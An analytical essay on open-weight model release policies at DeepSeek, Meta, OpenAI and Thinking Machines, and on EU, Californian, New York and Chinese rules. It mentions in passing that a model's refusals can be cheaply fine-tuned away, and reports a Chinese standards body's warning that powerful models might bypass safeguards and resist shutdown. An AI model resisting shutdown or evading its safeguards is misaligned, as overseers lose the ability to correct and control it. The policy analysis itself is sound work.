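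Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, make a similar criticism of OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. They call OpenAI's approach a moving target that is tied to the company's own framework and lacks external oversight. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against its High threshold, and METR reviewed the method, though it had no power to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Another developer could then have used those models as its baseline.

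Withholding a model achieves little when people can download another that is equally capable at the dangerous task and equally easy to run. If a sixth developer also has a model that scores 72, keeping it private doesn't stop an attacker, who can use model E, and it deprives everyone else of the new model's benefits. This common argument for release doesn't justify release E, because no equal model came before it.

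Developers may also release a model because they predict that a rival will soon release an equally capable one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival does so in two months and a 20% chance that it takes a year. Withholding the model would then delay the danger by four months on average, which could help people trying to fix vulnerable software. If every developer assumes that another will release first, they may all release their models and so make the prediction come true.

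An absolute test avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what level of capability is dangerous, and the available tests are poor at measuring whether a model has reached it. The developer also has to run the tests before it knows whether they are necessary. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concedes that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that developers should test such models anyway so that they notice a dangerous one before publishing it. It gives the example of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and copies continued to circulate after the official version disappeared.

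### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's earlier policy, as stated in a description of its models, was simply to publish all its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them freely. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports on a new document, *DeepSeek AI 系统性风险管理政策摘要* ("Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy"). The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI, and DeepSeek assigns a model to one of three tiers in each area.

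| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, testing without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek may not publish unless it can show, and records internally, a sufficient margin below its red lines |

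A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek has decided a model must not reach. Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee approves L2 releases. If DeepSeek can't show a large enough margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities.

Judging each area separately is better than using a general ranking, because an overall score can hide differences in specific abilities. Kimi K3 was among the best open-weight models overall but could not build a full exploit, while GLM-5.3 was much closer to the best closed models at that task.

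Under the policy, approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or through its API does not authorise the company to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek could therefore have a closed flagship and weaker open models, as OpenAI and Google do, though it has not announced plans to close any particular model.

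TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test models without service-level safeguards when considering them for open release. This requirement is sensible but less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which also removed the model's refusals.

The L1 rule has the same weakness as the marginal test. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for hacking is 70, the best open-weight model scores 65, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 72. That model is in L2, and the red-line analysis should prevent its release. A month later, a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model is now in L1, and the company may release it although it is no safer than before. The red lines therefore restrain DeepSeek only while it is ahead of other open developers in that area. A small model that runs on a personal computer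 will nearly always be in L1, because much larger open models are more capable.

Outsiders may also find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the stricter tiers. The company records the L3 safety margin internally, and its policy, as quoted by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

### Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines

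Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework covers the company's frontier models whether or not it publishes their weights, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Muse Glimmer falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" because Meta considers it generally less capable than Muse Spark.

A model isn't safe just because it is weaker than a flagship that is dangerous without safeguards. The reference point could also rise. If Meta applied the same reasoning but used its newer flagship, Muse Wonder, for comparison, a model as capable as Muse Spark 1.2 might no longer count as frontier AI.

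In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised that, as a further check, Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* says the company's independent directors will hold this power. SiliconANGLE reports that Zuckerberg also urged other leading developers to adopt similar arrangements.

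Such a board could be useful when Meta wants to reverse an earlier decision. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta declined to publish Muse Spark's weights earlier in the year because of safety concerns. Before Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, the directors could have asked whether the model's extra safety training would survive fine-tuning. But a board that approves criteria and reviews releases may not be able to veto a release. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who disagree with him still depend on him for their seats.

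OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from absolute risk. Under version 2, from April 2025, a model that reaches High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. Service-level safeguards can meet this requirement for a hosted model but not for an open one, so with current techniques a High rating would probably rule out publishing the weights.

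But the framework also considers marginal risk, so OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than DeepSeek's L1 rule, but they still allow OpenAI to lower its standard because of another company's release.

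METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including OpenAI's. Most set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger protection against weight theft for models that reach them. A developer would be inconsistent if it published weights that it was required to protect from theft, unless the danger had since fallen.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access in stages, which could include monitored access through a hosted service, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. This approach helps because the developer can reverse every stage except publishing the weights. If customers fine-tune a hosted model into something dangerous, the developer can delete the new version and delay publication.

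A staged release also gives defenders time to prepare. A model that is too risky to publish in January may be less risky by July if defenders have used it to find and fix vulnerabilities. But giving more defenders access also increases the chance that someone misuses the model, as Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges. The stages also have to be short to be useful, because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. A rival could publish an equivalent model before a year-long staged release ended.

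Hosted tests also reveal only some of what could happen after publication. They can show how customers change a model under supervision, but an attacker with the weights can train it for as long as they like on data that no host would accept. So the developer would still need to run its own worst-case test before the last stage.

### The EU's threshold

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, including large language models, since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Providers must document the model for regulators, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, but they must still adopt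 the copyright policy and publish the summary.

The exemption depends on the licence. The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer should qualify, because it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses or impose restrictions above a certain scale. Muse Spark Open probably would not qualify, because larger companies need Meta's agreement to sell access to it.

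The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. This could affect Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, though the company had not said whether it would publish the model's weights.

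Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

For a distilled model, the result may depend on whether the teacher's computing counts. The Act's Recital 111, which explains the threshold, includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so running a teacher to produce the student's training material would seem to count. The recital does not mention the much larger amount of computing used to train the teacher.

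At the usual 6 operations per parameter for each token, a model of Muse Glimmer's size would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 56 trillion training tokens. Counting the operations its teacher uses to process those tokens would lower that to about 38 trillion, assuming the teacher activates 42 billion parameters, as Muse Spark Open does, and processes each token once at 2 operations per parameter. If the teacher's own training also counted, the student could exceed the threshold before its training began. Counting it would make sense if the aim was to measure where the student's abilities came from, but the rule would also cover a tiny student that learned very little from a large teacher.

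Training compute is becoming a weaker guide to a model's danger as small models improve. Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matches the far larger GLM-5.2 on general benchmarks, but a dense model of its size would need about 62 trillion training tokens to cross the compute threshold.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become a provider under the Act. This generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the Commission's guidelines. The new provider is responsible only for the modification. For gpt-oss-120b, this threshold is about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

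Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so people who publish uncensored copies would almost never become providers this way. The original developer of a model below the systemic-risk threshold also has no duty under these rules to prevent harm from such copies. People who use one to commit a crime are still liable under criminal law, but that applies only after the harm or attempt.

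Marginal risk also appears in the voluntary Code of Practice that helps providers of systemic-risk models comply. METR's (2025) template for developers' safety frameworks, which is based mainly on that code, drops the duty to protect a model's weights against theft if people can already download a more capable model. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but each new release can lower the protection for other models, as in the worked example.

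### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about a twentieth of California's threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a covered model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models or prohibit their release. A later version of METR's template marks the duties that come from SB 53, so a developer can use one document to address both European and Californian rules.

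SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Pruning modifies an existing model, so a small model pruned from a flagship would seem to have the flagship's computing power counted in its total. A student model trained from random weights would not, even if it learned everything from the same flagship. Two small models with the same dangerous abilities could therefore have different legal status because their developers made them differently.

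Fine-tuners are unlikely to have duties under SB 53, because it applies to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. For example, a person who spends $100 removing the refusals from a frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a limited test of marginal risk. The definition excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly capable AI model. A developer can therefore argue that its model's output is already available in a textbook, but not that it is available from another company's model. This partly avoids the problem of cumulative releases, because each new model does not raise the baseline for judging later ones.

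The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. By the same estimate, gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million to train, so this clause would not have covered it even if OpenAI had distilled it from a frontier model. That version also prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an absolute test. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The original distillation clause is still an example of how a law could cover a small model because of its origins without lowering the computing threshold for everyone.

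### The dispute over prohibiting open weights

In an industry letter of July 2026, signatories including Google and Microsoft opposed prohibiting open weights, although both companies sell closed models. In his reply, Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that openness helps developers build safeguards. This challenges one claimed benefit of openness but doesn't show that a prohibition would work.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg objected to the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". He argued that most other developers build AI for companies and governments, which would give large institutions an advantage over individuals. Smaller open models support his case better than the largest ones, because individuals can run them on machines they already own. But a model too weak to compete with the flagships that institutions use does less to change the balance of power.

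Some safety researchers want a narrower restriction than a ban. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. A developer may be able to keep dangerous biology capabilities out of a model by filtering its training data, but withholding dangerous hacking capabilities may mean withholding the whole model.

To keep open releases possible, Özcan and colleagues call for research on safeguards that are harder to remove, better preparation for misuse, and shared standards with clear thresholds for publication. They also warn that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, goes much further. In Fortune (2026), he criticises Meta's plans as leading to "human replacement and disempowerment" and asks governments to arrange a pause on advanced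 AI development. His objection also applies to closed models, so keeping the weights private would not address it.

The US government has so far left open releases alone. The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The Next Web adds that a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risks but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. This seems backwards for safety, since developers can't recall open models. CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but testing after publication can only help people prepare for misuse of a model that attackers can already download.

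Zuckerberg has proposed giving the government access to new models while developers are still training them, so that it can prepare for hacking risks. If this applied to open models, the government would learn about a dangerous ability while the developer could still withhold the weights. He also wants fewer restrictions on the training data American companies can use.

Competition with China explains some of the reluctance to impose rules. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. A ban on releases by American developers alone would leave attackers with most of the strongest open models and give Western users fewer alternatives to Chinese ones.

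*Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. However, restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States would mostly affect law-abiding companies. Attackers could still download copies elsewhere, and the United States can't decide what Chinese companies publish.

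### Beijing's support and its warnings

China's government has supported open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that this support played a substantial role in the models' development but is not guaranteed to continue. Observers have been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but open releases were still coming in August 2026 (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

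In September 2025 a Chinese standards body linked to the country's internet regulator also warned that publishing models makes flaws harder to repair and makes it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", according to tech360.tv. Actualno reports that in its next framework, published a year later, the body warned for the first time that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. Beijing still accused Anthropic that autumn of raising alarms to push Chinese companies out of the AI race, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*.

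Until recently, Chinese rules mainly concerned public online services inside the country, and developers published little about the safety of their open models. An October analysis by SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models, had published safety test results. Some of the companies may have tested more models without publishing the results.

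DeepSeek's policy is significant even though it is voluntary, because it weakens the argument that restraint by American companies is pointless when Chinese ones will publish everything. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities. But DeepSeek's restraint would have a limited effect if its competitors did not follow, since customers and attackers could use other open models. If Moonshot or Z.ai published a stronger model, DeepSeek's L1 rule would allow it to publish a model it had held back.
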